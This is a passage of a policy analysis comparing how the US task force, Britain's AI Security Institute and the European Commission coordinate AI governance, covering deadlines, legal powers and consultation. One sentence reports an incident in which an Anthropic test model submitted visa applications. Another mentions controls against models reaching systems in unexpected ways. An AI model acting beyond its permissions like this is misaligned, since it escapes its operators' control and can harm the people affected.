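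None of the four leaders comes from Commerce or the science office, so the president didn't put either rival in charge. But the choice wasn't neutral in the older dispute over who should test models. In the spring, Commerce had resisted a plan to put an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and five months later the head of that office was coordinating AI policy across agencies.

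The president's announcement set a broad aim, to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the Force would have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due by 12 February 2027.

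At the first meeting, the Force asked the president's outside science advisers to study three kinds of risk. According to Gold, the study will cover threats to computer systems and essential services, biological threats and other dual-use technology, and how well developers control and answer for their models. The biological part matters because Executive Order 14409 left biology out of its tests. Clayton told CNBC that the meeting also set up protocols and committees, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

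*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the members divided up the rest of the work. Michael would build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross would run a group on the accord that AI companies had signed with the president in late September. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late notification. The members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

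### Dates for promises that had none

The September accord is a four-point plan that relies on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the accord, which had no deadlines.

The Force's clearest achievement so far is to have set deadlines. On 3 December, 60 days after the president announced the Force, its leaders met the six companies and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal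 standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

This was quick, and the White House published the dates the same day, so outsiders can check in January whether each company has hired an auditor. They can't make a similar check on the August framework, which is unpublished. But the promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

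Vinh Nguyen, the former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the task force will let the companies set up their own self-regulatory organisation, give it voluntary guidance, and then consider whether the government needs new powers over it. Clayton would be familiar with this model, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. Nguyen doubts that anyone would trust safety standards written by six companies alone. Under Nguyen's plan, a national laboratory or similar research centre would help choose what to measure, and outside groups could appeal to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice.

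### What the Force can order an agency to do

The president announced the Force without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force has since concentrated on using existing law. Existing law gives powers to particular agencies and officials, and a president can't transfer those powers to a task force just by announcing it.

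| What the Force might want | Who has the legal power | What the Force can do |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower export directive | Commerce | Ask Commerce, or take the dispute to the president |
| Biological tests under Executive Order 14409 | The president, who can amend the order | Recommend them |
| A different threshold for covered models | The NSA's director | Offer advice, though the order doesn't require the director to ask for it |
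| A lawsuit against a developer that misled customers | The FTC | Rely on Ferguson, who chairs the FTC |
| Incident reporting as a condition of military contracts | The Department of War | Rely on Michael to press for it |
| More money for the testing centre | Congress | Ask for it in the president's budget |

The Force can call meetings, collect information and give agencies deadlines they'll probably try to meet. It can't legally order Lutnick to withdraw a letter. The president can give that order and dismiss a secretary who refuses, so the Force's influence depends on how often agency heads expect the president to take its side. They'll treat a request from Clayton like an order if they expect the president to back it every time, but they have less reason to listen if someone like David Sacks can still change the president's mind with a phone call, as happened in May.

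The Force also can't compel developers to act. Its leaders can say they won't tolerate late incident reports, but the companies have only promised to cooperate. Ferguson and Michael could still put pressure on a company that broke that promise, because Ferguson can investigate it and Michael influences what the Pentagon buys.

The Force's link to the president has already become less certain. The Information calls Wiles the "then–Chief of Staff" and describes a void after staff upheavals, so at least one of the two people the Force was meant to report to has left that post. Informal coordination can work well while a trusted person does it, but agencies may have to renegotiate their roles when that person leaves. A coordinating office set up by statute would take longer to create, but it would be more likely to survive staff changes.

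The Force hasn't ended disputes in the cabinet either. On 11 November, Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026) relayed an Axios report that Bessent had challenged Lutnick over delays in keeping Nvidia's chips from China. The report described Lutnick as the main bottleneck, which the administration disputes. If the report is true, Bessent, a member of the Force, had to argue with the commerce secretary over a power that only Commerce could use, five weeks after the president appointed people to coordinate such matters. Five weeks is a short time to judge the Force by, and chip exports may never have been a high priority for it.

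### Britain's institute and its regulators' forum

The British government funded expertise rather than a coordinator. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce on frontier models with an initial £100 million, and the taskforce's chair reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By that November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its testers work in the same department as their policy colleagues and minister.

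This arrangement avoids one American problem, since nobody has to settle whether a spy agency or a standards body leads the testing of frontier models. The institute also has far more money than the American centre, and its record of finding vulnerabilities suggests that a government can do a good deal without a powerful coordinator if it funds one team well and keeps it in place. But the centre of government still mattered, because the prime minister's early support probably helped the institute get that money and hire good people.

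The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute had struggled to get early access to several leading models, although companies had agreed to testing five months earlier at the Bletchley Park summit. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A well-staffed institute can help developers, for example by warning them about a flaw they missed, but a company that expects bad news can still refuse access.

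Once a company builds a model into a product, British sector regulators take over. Four of them, covering competition, communications, data protection and finance, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which cannot make rules or overrule a member. In 2024 it began a one-year trial of a service that gave companies a joint answer to questions involving more than one of the four regulators. A bank unsure whether its chatbot met both financial and data-protection rules could ask both regulators at once.

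The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum costs little to run and lets each regulator keep its independence, but it covers only some of the relevant regulators. It doesn't include the medical devices regulator or the equality commission, which would matter to someone complaining about a recruitment tool. In 2021 a House of Lords committee proposed putting the forum on a statutory footing and adding more regulators. The government declined, and a regulator that disagrees with the others can still act on its own view.

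Ministers planned to deal with the lack of compulsory powers by passing a law. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, the government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and move the institute out of the department, at arm's length from ministers. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and the government still hadn't introduced it by the end of the year. Having the institute and the bill's drafters in one department didn't help much once the government's priorities had changed.

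### A consultation in less than a day

The European Commission shows what can go wrong when the centre of government is strong enough to rush other departments. On 27 November 2025, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, published findings on three proposals the Commission had treated as urgent. They concerned farm subsidies, migrant smuggling, and companies' duties to report on and prevent environmental and human rights harm. None was about AI, but the Commission clears its AI texts through the same departments.

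The inter-service consultation on the proposal on companies' duties reportedly lasted less than 24 hours, over a weekend, although even the fast track normally allows 48. The Commission also skipped the usual assessment of the proposal's effects and a full public consultation, and discussed its plans in meetings attended mainly by businesses. Anjinho found that the procedural failings in the three cases amounted to maladministration.

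The Commission replied that the circumstances were urgent, that its guidelines allow exceptions and that it had gathered opinions in other ways. Anjinho accepted that the Commission sometimes has to act fast, but criticized it for not properly explaining why these proposals were urgent or keeping good enough records of its reasons for skipping steps. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to be predictable and consistent in applying its rules on preparing laws, but the Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding.

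The damage from such a short deadline is greater in Brussels than it would be elsewhere because a department that doesn't reply counts as having agreed. Take the ten departments from the earlier example, which need ten days each on average and reply at random times. The expected number that reply before the deadline is:

10 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

where *t* is the number of days allowed. With the usual two weeks, between seven and eight departments would reply. With two days, fewer than two would, and with one day, only about one. The other nine would all appear to have agreed. If just one department could spot a particular flaw, it would have roughly a 10% chance of doing so in time, compared with 75% under the normal deadline.

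Officials work faster when the president's staff tell them to, and many will have seen earlier drafts, so these figures exaggerate the loss. But when departments have less than a day to review a draft, a rule meant to keep them from blocking it through inaction mainly prevents them from reading it.

A hurried consultation on AI guidance could miss a technical error like the EPA's mistaken formula, or leave out the one department that knows about medical devices. It could also favour whoever wrote the first draft. If a department that wanted strict safety tests wrote it, speed would help keep those tests in. In the case Anjinho examined, speed helped a proposal to reduce companies' duties.

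### Speed, content, publicity and independence

| | US: Super Intelligence Force | UK: institute and regulators' forum | EU: urgent Commission proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Dates for company promises within 60 days | Taskforce to institute in about seven months, but no bill by the end of 2025 | One internal consultation in under a day |
| **Content** | Voluntary commitments and a risk study | Tests, research and joint advice, with no power to make developers take part | Proposals for binding law, with less evidence about their effects |
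| **Publicity** | Published dates, while the testing framework stays secret | Published research, though some test results stay with developers | Published proposals, but not departments' replies |
| **Independence** | Leaders answer to the president, and companies hire their own auditors | The institute sits inside a ministry, while regulators keep their own powers | Departments answer to the same leadership, with an outside Ombudsman who can only recommend |

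All three central authorities found it easier to speed up work than to improve it. The Force got dates from six companies within weeks because it didn't ask them for anything compulsory. The Commission proposed binding law quickly, but partly by giving its own experts almost no time to object. Britain's institute has probably contributed the most technical knowledge, through money and staff rather than control over other agencies.

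Central control also tends to reduce independence, although governments can leave some checks outside it, as they have with the Ombudsman and the British regulators. In Washington, the testing centre's staff now report informally to the White House, whose allies include companies the centre tests. Publishing the results would let outsiders check whether politics had influenced the tests. A single regulator with its own statute might be better protected, but none of the three governments has created one for frontier models.

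A comparison of 24 countries suggests that coordinating bodies may not be what governments lack most. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker at evaluating models and verifying that developers had done what they promised. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study relies on public information up to the end of August 2026, so it can't count secret testing programmes or the Force. It was also published by the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, and is better at measuring whether arrangements exist than whether they work.

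By that standard, Michael's reporting system is the most valuable thing the Force could build, provided companies use it and the warnings reach the agencies that can act on them. The Force could also prove its value by using its access to the president to close a gap that the agencies can't close themselves. If the science advisers' study finds that nobody is responsible for testing covered models for biological risks, the president could add those tests to Executive Order 14409 without asking Congress.
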